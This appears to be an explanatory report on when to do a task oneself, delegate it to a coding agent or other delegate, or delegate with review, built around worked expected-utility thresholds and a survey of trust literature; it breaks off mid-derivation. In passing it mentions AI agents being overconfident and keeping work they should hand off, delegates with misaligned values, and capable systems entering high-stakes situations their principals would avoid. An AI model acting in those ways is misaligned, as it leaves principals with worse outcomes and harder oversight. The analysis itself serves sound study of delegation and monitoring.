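# Deciding whether to do a task oneself, delegate it, or delegate it with monitoring

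## The three options and what each one costs

Delegation means handing a task to someone else while still caring how it turns out. A software developer who needs a module to move customer records from an old system to a new one has three options. She can write the module herself. She can give the job to a coding agent, a program built on a language model that writes and runs code with little supervision, and use the result without checking it. Or she can have the agent write the module and review the code before it goes live, rewriting it if she finds it broken. Writing the module herself takes hours of her own time, using the agent's code unchecked risks putting a bad module into use, and reviewing the code takes effort.

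The delegator and the delegate can each be a human or a machine. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, considers people who delegate to AI agents, AI agents that delegate to people, and AI agents that delegate to one another. In this framework, an AI agent with a task can do it alone, pass it to a sub-agent whose capabilities it knows fully, or pass it to an outside agent, familiar or new. The comparison works the same way in all these cases, so the developer and her coding agent can serve as the example for all of them.

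### The options

The *delegator* is whoever wants the task done, and the *delegate* is whoever might do it instead. Other writers call them trustor and trustee, client and contractor, or principal and agent. The last pair is confusing because "agent" always means the delegate in economics, but in computer science it means any program that acts with some independence, which may well be the delegator.

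*Self-performance* means that the delegator does the task herself. In plain delegation, she hands it over and accepts the result. In delegation with *monitoring*, she hands it over, gets feedback on the work, and can intervene in time to correct errors. *Intervention* covers stopping the work, correcting it, repairing it or taking it over. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker with the same three choices, which they call manual work, pure delegation and verified delegation. In the 392 trials of *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose to verify 230 times, declined the AI's help 114 times and delegated fully 48 times.

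A fourth option is to leave the task undone. Burnett, Norman and Sycara, in *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, include this option in their decision tree, in which the delegator abstains if no candidate offers her more, on average, than abstaining would. This option matters more when she can't do the task herself. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, distinguish weak dependence, where the delegator could do the task alone but prefers not to, from strong dependence, where she lacks the expertise, local knowledge or speed. A strongly dependent delegator must choose between delegating and doing nothing. If she delegates, she can still reject bad work, but she may need someone else to fix it.

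Falcone and Castelfranchi list four arrangements for checking a delegated task: the delegate checks its own work, a third party checks it, nobody does, or the delegator checks it herself. Having a coding agent run its own tests before it reports back is still plain delegation if the developer never looks at the results. The tests may raise the chance that the module works, but she learns nothing from them that she could act on.

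In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker either always delegates or never does, even though the model allows a blend, such as delegating with a probability of 60 percent. The worker chooses a probability of delegating and an amount of verification effort. For any given effort, the worker's utility is a straight line in the probability, so it is highest at one end of the range unless the line is flat. A small change in ability can therefore switch the worker between always and never delegating. Partial delegation needs an extra assumption, such as delegation costs that rise nonlinearly, which Huang and colleagues also explore.

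### What enters the comparison

The quantities below share one unit, which could be money or hours of the developer's time. The right-hand column holds the running example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| V | value of a successful outcome | 100 |
| L | loss from a failure that nobody corrects | 100 |
| s | probability that the delegator succeeds if she does the task herself | 1 |
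| k | cost of doing it herself | 40 |
| p | trust: her probability that the delegate succeeds without correction | left open |
| c | cost of delegating, including instruction and payment | 10 |
| m | cost of monitoring | 5 |
| d | probability that monitoring reveals an error, if there is one | 0.8 |
| f | probability that monitoring flags work that was in fact good | 0 |
| r | cost of intervening | 40 |
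| W | value of a catch, V + L − r | 160 |

Leaving the task undone counts as zero, so if the developer never gets her module, she neither gains 100 nor loses 100. A module that silently corrupts customer records is worse than no module, so L has its own entry. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) note more generally in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* that any failed plan wastes the resources spent on it and leaves the goal unmet, and that some failures also damage other goals, such as the delegator's reputation.

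W is calculated the same way. Without a repair, a faulty module leaves the developer at −100. With one, she has a working module worth 100 but spends 40 on the repair, which leaves her at 60. W is the difference, 160. Huang and colleagues use a nearly identical term, except that their worker may fail again when redoing the task, so they multiply the 200 at stake by the worker's own chance of success before subtracting the cost. In their illustration, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. The running example simplifies this by setting the worker's chance to 1. The repair costs as much as doing the task oneself because the developer rewrites the module from scratch. A small patch would cost less, and some errors can't be repaired by the time anyone sees them, so the form and timing of an intervention matter a good deal.

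In this notation, trust is a probability, p, attached to a particular delegate and a particular task. A coding agent may deserve a p of 0.95 for a date parser and 0.5 for a payment system. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives a reason to estimate p separately for each task even when an AI system's values differ from the user's. Trusting such a system no matter the problem would require near-perfect alignment, but delegating to it in one specific context can be rational despite significant misalignment, because the system may be more accurate there or have better options available.

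*Confidence in the estimate* is the amount of evidence behind p, which is separate from how high p is. Seven successes in ten past jobs and 700 in 1,000 both suggest a p of about 0.7, but three failures in a row should lower the first estimate a lot and the second hardly at all.

The task features that Tomašev and colleagues list affect different symbols. Criticality, or how severe the consequences of failure are, mostly determines L. Verifiability determines m and d. A formal proof, for example, is much easier to check than open-ended research. Reversibility determines r, since a delegator can discard a drafted email without consequence but cannot recall one that has been sent.

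The entries are not fully independent either. A longer instruction raises c and often raises p. The gain in p is limited because, as Falcone and Castelfranchi argue, the delegator frequently cannot specify everything in advance. Some of the knowledge the task needs is local and turns up only during the work.

One possible cost of delegating doesn't fit the table well. People value some activities for their own sake, and *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey on AI agents in everyday life and work, raises the possibility that delegating them takes away part of that value even when the task succeeds. A developer who likes writing importers should count the lost pleasure only once, either by adding it to c or by subtracting it from k.

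### Expected utility

The delegator has to choose before she knows how things will turn out. The standard way to compare her options is by expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person choosing. To find the expected utility of an option, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If an option has a utility of 50 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, its expected utility is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 20 = 22. She should prefer it to a certain utility of 20, but not to a certain utility of 25. Any single try yields either 50 or −20, but the average over many tries approaches 22.

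For the delegation problem the sum takes this form:

expected utility = V × P(success) − L × P(failure) − expected costs

Huang and colleagues use the same expression with different letters. Doing the task oneself, delegating it, and delegating it with monitoring differ only in the probabilities and costs that go into the expression. Under monitoring, "success" includes work that the delegator had to rescue. The developer incurs the cost c of instructing the agent whether or not the module works, and the cost m of reviewing it whether or not she finds anything. She incurs the cost r only if she intervenes, so it is multiplied by the probability that she does.

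The numbers must be utilities, which are not always proportional to money. For example, a firm that could not survive losing its customer records should set L far above the cost of restoring them.

Castelfranchi and Falcone note that trust comes in degrees, but the decision to delegate is yes or no, depending on whether there is enough trust. In the formula, p can take any value from 0 to 1, but the best option changes only when p crosses a threshold.

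### Influencing the delegate and correcting the work

Suppose the developer hires a freelance programmer instead of using a coding agent. If the freelancer knows that she will read every line and pay only for working code, he will probably test more carefully and leave fewer errors for her to find. If he doesn't expect a review, he will work as usual, and the review will help only through the errors she catches.

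The names for these two functions come from *Trust and control* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000). "Pushing or influencing control" is meant to prevent mistakes and violations, while "safety, correction, or adjustment control" is meant to prevent damage after a mistake has happened. The two need different mathematics, even though a single review can serve both purposes.

When the purpose of monitoring is to correct errors, p is fixed, so errors occur with probability 1 − p whatever the delegator does. The gross benefit of a review is (1 − p)dW, where d is the chance of spotting an error and W is the value of catching it. Only the delegator makes a choice, so she can decide using expected utility alone.

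For influence, p depends on the control itself. To work out how much p changes, the delegator needs a model of the delegate: how burdensome he finds the effort, what he gains from a good result, and how much checking he expects. Each person's best choice depends on the other's, so she has to solve for both together, a problem studied in game theory and the economics of incentives. Even the direction of the change is uncertain, since Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that control can make a delegate more or less reliable. Judging a review by the errors it catches can also understate its value. If the prospect of a review made the freelancer perfectly careful, the developer would never find an error and might conclude that reviewing was a waste of time.

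Whether a single number can represent trust depends on the same distinction. Castelfranchi and Falcone think it cannot, and in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* they define the degree of trust as a product of the delegator's beliefs about the delegate's opportunity, ability and willingness, which they assume are independent. Suppose one freelancer is fully able but gives the job proper attention only 70 percent of the time, and another always tries but has the skill for only 70 percent of such jobs. With no outside obstacles, both have a p of 0.7. The difference between them is irrelevant for correction, provided that their errors are equally easy to find and fix. It is most of what matters for influence, because scrutiny and pay can affect willingness but can't supply a missing skill during the job. The objection therefore seems right for influence, but a single p is still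 mostly adequate for calculations about correction.

### Two lines of work

Economists were the first to study the problem of the unwilling delegate. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, open with Adam Smith's 1776 remark that company directors cannot be expected to watch over other people's money as anxiously as their own. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The resulting *agency costs* are what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct ("bonding"), and the residual loss, which is the harm to the principal from whatever divergence remains. The paper deals more with diverging interests than with agents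 who try and fail.

Computer scientists began studying trust in the 1990s, for systems in which independent programs had to rely on one another. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, offered a formalism that programmers could build into an artificial agent so it could make decisions based on trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of Trust for MAS. Cognitive Anatomy, Social Importance, and Quantification* (MAS stands for multi-agent systems), tied trust to the mental background of delegation and explained why trust is a bet. Much of the later research was about how an agent should estimate others' trustworthiness. Burnett and colleagues complained in 2011 that deciding whom to trust, and whether to trust at all, had received less attention.

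Their own model combines probabilities of success from a trust model with contracts from principal-agent economics, and the delegator picks the strategy with the highest expected utility. They were concerned that where agents come and go quickly, nobody has a track record, so cautious delegators refuse to delegate and no track record ever forms. Monitoring and incentives can get the first interactions started.

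"Monitoring" means different things in these works. Jensen and Meckling include budget restrictions, compensation policies and operating rules, all of which influence the agent. In the model of Burnett and colleagues, monitoring lets the delegator see how much effort the delegate chose, so that she can tie payment to effort and learn for next time, but it doesn't let her fix the work. The developer's review is narrower. For 5 units, she inspects the finished module before it goes live, with an 80 percent chance of finding a fault if there is one and time left to rewrite the code.

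## Doing the task or handing it over: how much trust is enough

Suppose the developer has no time to review anything. She can write the module herself or put the agent's code into use unread. Delegating is worth pV − (1 − p)L − c to her, and doing the work herself is worth sV − (1 − s)L − k, so she should delegate when

pV − (1 − p)L − c > sV − (1 − s)L − k

Both sides contain −L, which cancels out. What remains is p(V + L) − c > s(V + L) − k, and dividing by V + L gives the lowest acceptable probability, p*:

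p* = s − (k − c) / (V + L)

The fraction is what she saves by delegating, k − c, divided by the difference between success and failure, V + L. In the running example she saves 30 and the difference is 200, so p* = 1 − 30/200 = 0.85. At that probability, delegation yields 85 − 15 − 10 = 60, the same as the 100 − 40 she gets from writing the module herself. She can therefore accept an agent that fails in up to 15 of every 100 such jobs.

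### What moves the threshold

| Change to the running example | Lowest acceptable p |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| V and L both fall to 50 | 0.70 |
| V and L both rise to 200 | 0.925 |
| V and L both rise to 1,000 | 0.985 |
| Her own success probability s falls to 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Her time becomes scarcer, and k rises to 70 | 0.70 |
| The task is quick for her, and k falls to 15 | 0.975 |
| She cannot do the task at all | 0.55 |

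A delegate can be less reliable than the delegator and still be the better choice, because the effort she saves can outweigh some extra failures. As the stakes grow, it outweighs fewer of them, so the minimum reliability she should require rises towards her own, s, but never passes it as long as delegating takes less effort than doing the work. If instructing the agent takes longer than writing the code, c exceeds k, and she should delegate only to someone better at the task than she is.

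The threshold rises one for one with the worker's own skill, s. With the costs and stakes of the running example, the worker in Huang and colleagues' illustration, whose s is 0.75, has a threshold of 0.60 and should hand the task to the weaker AI, whose p is 0.65. If she wrongly believed her s was 0.95, she would set the threshold at 0.80 and keep the task. People often misjudge their own skill, and AI models may be no better at judging theirs. Tomašev and colleagues count knowledge of one's own capabilities as part of calibrating trust, and they warn that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when wrong. An overconfident AI agent would keep work that it should pass to a sub-agent.

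The value of the delegator's time can change from week to week while everyone's skill stays the same. If a deadline raises k from 40 to 70, an agent with a p of 0.75 becomes good enough for a job that the developer was right to do alone the week before.

The last row of the table needs a different calculation, because a delegator who can't do the task has to compare delegating it with leaving it undone, which has a value of zero. She should delegate when pV − (1 − p)L − c is positive, which means when p exceeds (L + c)/(V + L) = 110/200 = 0.55. A customer who can't program therefore needs less trust in the agent than the developer does. Someone who can either do the task herself or leave it undone needs a p above both thresholds, and in the running example the higher one is 0.85.

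Near the threshold, a small mistake about p does little harm. Each percentage point of p changes expected utility by 2 units, so a developer who delegates at 0.80 ends up 10 units worse off than if she had written the module herself. Because expected utility is linear in p, only her best estimate of p matters for this choice. How much evidence she has for that estimate starts to matter when she can check the work or use what she learns on the next job.

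### Thresholds from costs and thresholds by convention

Marsh gave his artificial agents a rule of the same general shape. An agent works out how much it trusts a partner in the situation at hand, works out a cooperation threshold, and cooperates if the trust is higher. His two formulas, in simplified notation, are:

situational trust = U × I × T

cooperation threshold = R / (C + T) × I

U is the utility the agent expects from the situation, on a scale from −1 to 1. I is importance, the agent's own judgement of how much the situation matters to it at the time, from 0 to 1. T is the agent's general trust in the partner, estimated from past dealings. It ranges from −1, for complete distrust, to just under 1. Marsh excludes 1, which would be blind trust, because he thinks blind trust involves no consideration of the partner and so isn't trust. R is the perceived risk and C is the partner's perceived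 competence, and neither can be negative.

Suppose U = 0.8, T = 0.7, C = 0.8, R = 0.5 and I = 1. Situational trust is 0.56 and the threshold is 0.33, so the agent cooperates. If importance falls to 0.5, they fall to 0.28 and 0.17, and the agent still cooperates. Importance multiplies both sides of the comparison, so no value above zero can change the decision, although Marsh introduced importance to capture something that utility leaves out.

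Marsh saw that an important job could reasonably call for more trust, because it has to be done well, or for less, because it has to get done somehow. For urgent jobs he offers an alternative threshold, R / ((C + T) × I), which falls as importance rises. With the same numbers and an importance of 0.5, this threshold is 0.67 and the agent now refuses, so the same beliefs about the same partner lead to opposite decisions depending on which formula the designer picked. For any importance below 1, the formula for urgent jobs also gives a higher threshold than the ordinary one, a result Marsh calls "problematic and paradoxical".

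Under the expected-utility rule, the designer doesn't have to pick between Marsh's two intuitions about importance, because each is right for delegators with different alternatives. Suppose V rises from 100 to 300 and nothing else changes. The threshold rises from 0.85 to 0.925 for the developer, who can write the module herself, but falls from 0.55 to 0.275 for the customer, who can't program. A more valuable job calls for a more reliable delegate if the delegator could do it well herself, but justifies accepting a less reliable one if otherwise nobody would do it.

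His formula for the threshold has a worse problem when trust is negative. Suppose a partner has a competence of 0.4 and a general trust of −0.9, and risk, importance and utility are all at their maximum of 1. Situational trust is then −0.9, which is above the threshold of 1/(0.4 − 0.9) = −2, so the agent cooperates with a partner it almost completely distrusts. Marsh marks such negative thresholds as nonsensical and suggests that later versions might drop general trust from the denominator.

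In Marsh's model, an agent's disposition also determines how it calculates T from past experience. Optimists take the highest trust value they remember, pessimists the lowest and realists the average. If the remembered values for a partner are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the other numbers stay as in the first example, a realist cooperates and a pessimist refuses. The expected-utility rule doesn't allow for such dispositions, because a delegator who takes the best or worst job on record as her estimate of p has misestimated it.

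A variable threshold follows from the possible losses and gains. Marsh quotes the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who argued that the threshold should be higher when misplaced trust could do more harm than refusing to trust, as it could for a soldier deciding whether to walk about in view of the enemy. But the exact threshold is a convention, because nothing about those losses and gains implies that risk should be divided by the sum of competence and trust. Neither of Marsh's formulas has a term for the agent's own skill or for the burden of doing the job alone. These gaps matter less for Marsh's purposes than for a delegator who relied only on the formulas, because he meant his formalism to supplement an agent's existing reasoning, not replace it.

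### What p is made of

Neither approach explains where the delegator's estimate comes from. Castelfranchi and Falcone do, with their product of beliefs, in which willingness is itself a product:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

willingness = intention × persistence

Each factor is the strength of the delegator's belief that the corresponding condition holds. Because the factors are multiplied, all of them must be high for the degree of trust to be high. A freelancer who scores 0.95 on opportunity, ability, intention and persistence has a degree of trust of 0.81, which is below the developer's threshold. He would need about 0.96 on all four to reach it.

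The multiplication is valid only if the factors are independent. They may not be, because, as Castelfranchi and Falcone point out, a capable delegate is also better at spotting and creating opportunities. Suppose opportunity and ability each have a probability of 0.9 and willingness is certain. If the two are independent, the delegate succeeds with probability 0.81. If he always lacks both on the same jobs, the probability is 0.90, and if he never lacks both on the same job, it is 0.80. The developer's threshold of 0.85 lies inside that range, so the independence assumption alone could decide whether she delegates. She can avoid the assumption by multiplying the probability that the freelancer has the opportunity by the probability that he has the necessary ability when he has the opportunity.

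Another difficulty is that the strength of a belief, as they define it, combines how probable the fact is with how far the delegator trusts the belief itself. A well-supported probability of 0.7 and a poorly supported one of 0.9 might then receive the same score. To use their product as p, the delegator would have to separate the probabilities from the evidence behind them.

Castelfranchi and Falcone's test for whether there is enough trust compares the risk accepted in case of failure with the expected utility in case of success. At a p of 0.7, the developer's expected gain is 70 and her expected loss is 30, so the agent passes. But after subtracting the delegation cost, she expects a net gain of 30, compared with 60 if she writes the module herself. Castelfranchi and Falcone note that the full equation must also include other possible delegations and actions. Including the option of doing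 the work herself raises the minimum p for delegation from just over one half to 0.85.

### A limit on damage

Castelfranchi and Falcone doubt that weighing probabilities against payoffs is always enough. They add an "acceptable damage" threshold, which rules out any option whose failure would do too much harm, however unlikely the failure and however large the possible gain. They recommend the threshold for artificial decision makers as well as for people. If the developer set hers at 80, she could never use unreviewed code for this module, because L is 100. This would be true even at a p of 0.999, where delegation would be worth 89.8 to her and doing it herself would be worth 60.

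No finite value of L has quite the same effect as a fixed limit on damage. Raising L to 10,000 lifts the developer's threshold to 0.997, which excludes nearly every delegate but would still admit a good enough one. The best argument for a fixed limit is that people can rarely establish such a high probability. An agent that fails 3 percent of the time would complete 100 jobs without a failure about once in twenty tries. A developer who took such a record as proof that p was 1 would delegate at serious risk unless a damage limit stopped her.

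The limit has to apply to her own work too. If she succeeds 99 percent of the time and her failures would do as much harm as the agent's, a limit that rules out the agent also rules her out, and the module never gets written. A delegator who applies the limit only to others will keep dangerous tasks for herself even when she is more likely to fail than they are.

### Whether trust adds anything to probability

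The economist Oliver Williamson thought the word "trust" had no place in the analysis of commerce. In his view, people who say they trust a business partner have accepted a calculated risk, which the probabilities, gains and losses already describe. "Reference to trust adds nothing," he wrote, and he wanted to reserve the word for relations between family, friends and lovers. The formula for p* seems to support him, since p is its only measure of the delegate's reliability.

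Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that if trust were only a subjective probability, Williamson would be right to get rid of the concept. They mainly reply that the same probability can have different causes, which need different remedies. Suppose a freelancer is skilled enough for 90 percent of the developer's jobs and always willing, but gets access to the old customer database only 80 percent of the time. His p is 0.72, too low for her to hire him. If she can arrange guaranteed access, his p rises to 0.90. Hiring him is then worth 70 to her, so she should pay up to 10 to guarantee access. The same arrangement would not raise p for an equally skilled freelancer who always has access but gives up on 20 percent of jobs.

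Castelfranchi and Falcone also claim that people with the same overall estimate may decide differently depending on whether they doubt the delegate or the circumstances. This may well be true, but their only support is imagined remarks, such as one from someone who trusts a colleague completely but thinks the task is impossible. A delegator who maximised expected utility would treat the two cases alike, unless one kind of failure did more damage or was one she could do something about.

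In another of their examples, an anxious father's daughter is going out with a boy from her brother's school. The father would ask his son about the boy's character and upbringing rather than the probability that the boy will assault her, and would ignore the colour of the boy's car. Williamson could answer that character is simply evidence about the probability. But to tell which facts are evidence, the father still needs some idea of what makes people behave well or badly, and a probability alone doesn't give him that.

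Williamson seems right that, at the moment of choice, the delegator needs only p, the stakes and the costs. Before then, she has to estimate p and may be able to raise it, and Castelfranchi and Falcone's components are more useful than the total for both purposes. Their argument shows that she needs several probabilities, though an economist could write those down without using the word "trust".

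### Delegating every decision

So far p has applied to a single task. The developer might prefer to give the agent all her work instead of deciding case by case. Suppose half her jobs are date parsers, for which the agent has a p of 0.95, and half are payment systems, for which it has a p of 0.5. Every job has the costs and stakes of the running example. She averages 35 per job if she hands over everything, 60 if she keeps everything, and 70 if she hands over only the parsers.

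*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* covers a broader kind of delegation, in which the delegate chooses among options on the principal's behalf. In the simplest case, the two share the same values and differ only in their beliefs. Suppose there are two equally likely states and two bets. The first bet wins 1 in one state and loses 1 in the other, and the second does the reverse. The principal can't tell the states apart, so either bet is worth 0 to her. The delegate assigns a probability of 0.8 or 0.9 to the true state, so it always picks the winning bet, and delegating is worth 1.

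Being willing to delegate every possible decision requires much more than this. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that it is rational only if the principal *totally trusts* the delegate. Total trust means that for any quantity X and any number t, if the principal learned that the delegate expected X to be at least t, she would expect X to be at least t too.

If she would discount the agent's forecast of even one quantity, someone could construct a decision that she should keep. Suppose the agent tends to be too optimistic about revenue, so that when it expects a new feature to earn at least 50, she expects only 40 on average. If the feature costs exactly 50 to build, the agent will build it in all of those cases and, by her estimate, lose an average of 10. She would do better to refuse every time. The theorem also holds in the other direction, so with total trust and shared values, she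 would not do better by keeping any decision.

The requirement is even stricter if the delegate may have different values. If the principal learned exactly what the delegate believed and wanted, the delegate would have to share any preference she then had for one act over another. She would also have to consider one event at least as likely as another whenever the delegate considered it more likely. The proof assumes that the delegate is certain of its own beliefs and values and that the range of possible acts is wide. With so many acts to choose from, almost any disagreement will affect at least one choice.

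Much weaker conditions are enough when the principal knows what kind of decision is coming. In one example, she will have to accept or refuse a bet on rain, which she thinks has a 50 percent chance. The delegate always forecasts either a 60 or a 40 percent chance of rain, but she believes that it always rains after a forecast of 60 and never after 40. She disagrees with the delegate's probabilities, and at some odds she would accept a bet that the delegate turns down. Delegating is still at least as good as choosing for herself, whatever the odds, because the delegate knows the forecast and she doesn't.

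Alice can also delegate without expecting to do better on every problem, as long as the delegate's mistakes would lose her less on average than her own, given the problems that are likely to come up. In another example, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it and take the amount or leave it and get nothing. On her own, she opens it and averages 2. Bob can look into a different box and learn one amount that isn't in hers. If he wanted exactly what she wants, he would leave her box closed only after seeing the 8, and she would average 2.33. But Bob values an opened box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, and his choices bring her average down to 1.92, so she should decide for herself. If his values differed from hers by only half a unit, he would make the same choices as if he shared her values exactly, and she should delegate.

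A delegate may also have access to problems that the principal would never face, which the paper on misalignment calls its *reach*. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can access only three boxes, while Bob can access those three and two better ones. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 on her own and 1.9 through Bob. He could charge her up to about 1.23 per box and still be worth hiring. Greater reach can also make delegation worse, since a more capable system may enter high-stakes situations that its principal would have avoided.

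The fee needs the same care as any other cost of delegating. In an example with larger sums, the box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and Alice leaves it closed because it is worth −$12.50 on average. Bob can again look into another box, this time for $50. The published scores favour hiring him, but they appear to be mistaken. What he sees can improve her choice only if it is the −$400, which happens a quarter of the time. The remaining amounts then average about $117, so the information is worth at most about $29 to her, which is less than his fee.

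These results assume that both parties consistently maximise expected utility. The paper says this is rarely accurate, particularly for AI systems built on neural networks, and offers the results as a benchmark. The finding that a principal cannot safely delegate everything to an imperfectly aligned system should hold even without this assumption, because opaque and inconsistent systems are harder to trust than idealised ones. The findings that favour delegation in particular contexts are less robust, since each depends on how well the principal can predict the delegate's choices and the problems it will face.

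## When delegation with monitoring beats both alternatives

Suppose the developer now has time to review the agent's module before it goes live. With probability p the module works, and she gets V. With probability (1 − p)d it is faulty and she notices, so she rewrites it and gets V − r. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it is faulty and she misses the fault, which loses her L. She pays c to instruct the agent and m to review the module in every case, so delegating with monitoring is worth

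pV + (1 − p)d(V − r) − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c − m

With the running example's values and a p of 0.9, the agent gets 90 of 100 modules right, which are worth 9,000. The developer finds and rewrites eight of the ten faulty ones, which nets her 60 each, or 480 in total. The other two go live and lose her 200 in total. Instructions and reviews for all 100 jobs subtract 1,500, leaving 7,780, or 77.8 per job. She would average 70 per job if she used the agent's code unread and 60 if she wrote every module herself.

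Monitored and plain delegation lead to the same outcome when the module works and when she misses a fault. They differ only in the cost of the review and in the faults she catches, each of which improves her position by W. The formula therefore reduces to

monitored delegation = plain delegation + (1 − p)dW − m

Reviewing beats not reviewing when (1 − p)dW exceeds m. This rule holds if she never mistakes good code for bad and always finds faults in time to repair them.

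### The two thresholds

In the running example, plain delegation is worth 90 − 200(1 − p) and monitored delegation is worth 85 − 72(1 − p). Each additional percentage point in the probability of failure lowers the expected value by 2 units if the developer uses the code unread, but by only 0.72 if she reviews it.

| Option | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.85 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
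| Write it herself | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Delegate and use it unread | −10 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 86 |
| Delegate and review | 49 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 83.6 |

Monitored delegation equals self-performance when 72(1 − p) = 25, at a p of about 0.65. It equals plain delegation when 128(1 − p) = 5, at a p of about 0.96. She should write the module herself if p is below 0.65, delegate and review if p is between 0.65 and 0.96, and use the code unread if p is higher still. For a delegator who always succeeds at the task herself, the general formulas are:

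lower threshold = 1 − (k − c − m) / (V + L − dW)

upper threshold = 1 − m / (dW)

In the lower threshold, k − c − m is the effort she saves when the agent gets the job right. V + L − dW is her average loss from a faulty module, given that she catches some faults and has to repair them.

Without reviews, the developer would delegate only if p was at least 0.85. With reviews, an agent that fails a third of the time is good enough. At a p of 0.65, she would rewrite 28 of every 100 modules and let seven broken ones go live. Her effort would fall from 40 to 26.2 per job, a saving of 13.8, which is slightly less than the average loss of 14 from the broken modules.

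A review improves more on plain delegation when the agent is less reliable. At a p of 0.5, it raises the result from −10 to 49, but the developer would still do better by writing the module herself, which gets her 60. Compared with the better of her other two options, reviewing gains her nothing at 0.65, the most at 0.85 (14.2), and nothing again at 0.96. Monitoring is therefore most useful when her trust in the agent is near the level at which she would otherwise be undecided between doing the work and delegating it, which can be well above one half.

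A more reliable agent can also lead to more failures. When p is 0.95, the developer reviews the code, and 1 percent of modules fail in use. If p rises to 0.97, she stops reviewing, and 3 percent fail. She is better off, with 84 per job instead of 81.4, because she no longer spends 5 on each review. The people whose records the module handles may be worse off, unless her figure for L includes their losses.

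Medicine has an older version of this rule. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* lists three options for a doctor whose patient may have tuberculosis: treat without testing, test first, or neither test nor treat. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains Pauker and Kassirer's finding that having a test available splits the single treatment threshold in two. The doctor neither tests nor treats if the probability of disease is below the testing threshold, treats without testing if it is above the test-treatment threshold, and tests first if it is in between. The developer's single threshold of 0.85 splits into 0.65 and 0.96 in the same way.

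A medical test is useful only if its result could change the treatment. If tuberculosis is so likely that the doctor would treat even after a negative result, she gains nothing from the test, even if it is free. The developer's review always has some use as long as she raises no false alarms, because any fault she finds is real and worth repairing. She stops reviewing when p is above 0.96 only because a review costs 5. A clean review doesn't prove that the module works, but it can raise the probability from 0.65 to 0.90.

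These results hold only when monitoring allows repair, which it does not in Burnett and colleagues' model. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025), a principal can delegate, inspect or search for herself, but inspection protects her against an agent that may lie about the value of its proposal.

### When the middle band disappears

The middle band narrows from both sides as the cost of review, m, increases. If m rises from 5 to 10, the developer should review only when p is between 0.72 and 0.92. At m = 19.2, both thresholds reach 0.85 and the band closes.

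They meet there because 0.85 is the p at which writing the module and using it unread are equally good. If a review doesn't pay at that point, it doesn't pay anywhere. With a better agent there are fewer faults to catch, so a review adds even less to plain delegation. With a worse agent, monitored delegation loses value while self-performance stays at 60. The band therefore exists only if (1 − p*)dW exceeds m, where p* is the threshold for plain delegation. For a delegator who always succeeds herself, the condition becomes

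m < (k − c)dW / (V + L) = 30 × 128 / 200 = 19.2

The next table shows how the band moves when other entries change. The developer repairs a module by rewriting it, so r changes along with k.

| Change to the running example | Write it herself below | Use it unread above | Threshold without reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| V and L both fall to 50 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| V and L both rise to 200 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.925 |
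| V and L both rise to 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| k and r both rise to 70 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| s falls to 0.9, for repairs as well | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| k and r both fall to 15 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |

Higher stakes move the band upwards and make it narrower. They also raise the most that the developer would pay for a review. As V and L grow, this maximum rises from 19.2 towards (k − c)d, which is 24. She would never pay more than that for this review, however much was at stake, because she could always write the module herself.

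The last row has no band because the task is too quick. Instructing the agent and reviewing its code would together cost 15, as much as writing the module herself, and she might still miss some of the agent's mistakes. She should write it herself unless she trusts the agent enough to use its code without reviewing it.

A customer who can't program can't write the module herself, but she can still benefit from checking it. Suppose she tries the module on a copy of her records, which costs 5 and reveals 80 percent of faults, and throws the module away if it fails. She can't repair it, so finding a fault only saves her the loss of 100, but that still lowers the p she needs from 0.55 to 0.29. If p is above about 0.94, she should skip the trial.

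### Choosing how closely to check

So far, the developer's review has had a fixed depth, but Huang and colleagues let the worker choose how closely to check. They also use several of the same letters with different meanings, so the table converts their notation to this report's. It adds x for the probability of delegating and e for the depth of checking, both from 0 to 1.

| Quantity | Running example | Huang and colleagues |
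|---|---|---|
| Value of success, loss from failure | V, L | b_W, ℓ_W |
| Worker's chance of success | s | p_w |
| AI's chance of success | p | p_a |
| Cost of doing the task, and of redoing it | k, r | C_w for both |
| Cost of delegating | c | C_a |
| Probability of delegating | x | d |
| Depth of checking | e | s |
| Chance of detecting an error at that depth | d(e) | φ(s) |
| Cost of checking to that depth | m(e) | C_v(s) |

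The worker succeeds if she does the task properly herself, if the AI does, or if she catches an AI error and then redoes the task properly:

P(success) = (1 − x)s + xp + x(1 − p)d(e)s

Her expected cost is

(1 − x)k + x[c + m(e) + (1 − p)d(e)k]

If she keeps the task, she pays k. If she delegates, she pays for the AI and the checking, and she pays k as well whenever she finds an error, because she then starts again from scratch. Putting both formulas into the expected utility and collecting the terms that contain x gives

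utility = utility of doing it herself + x × G(e)

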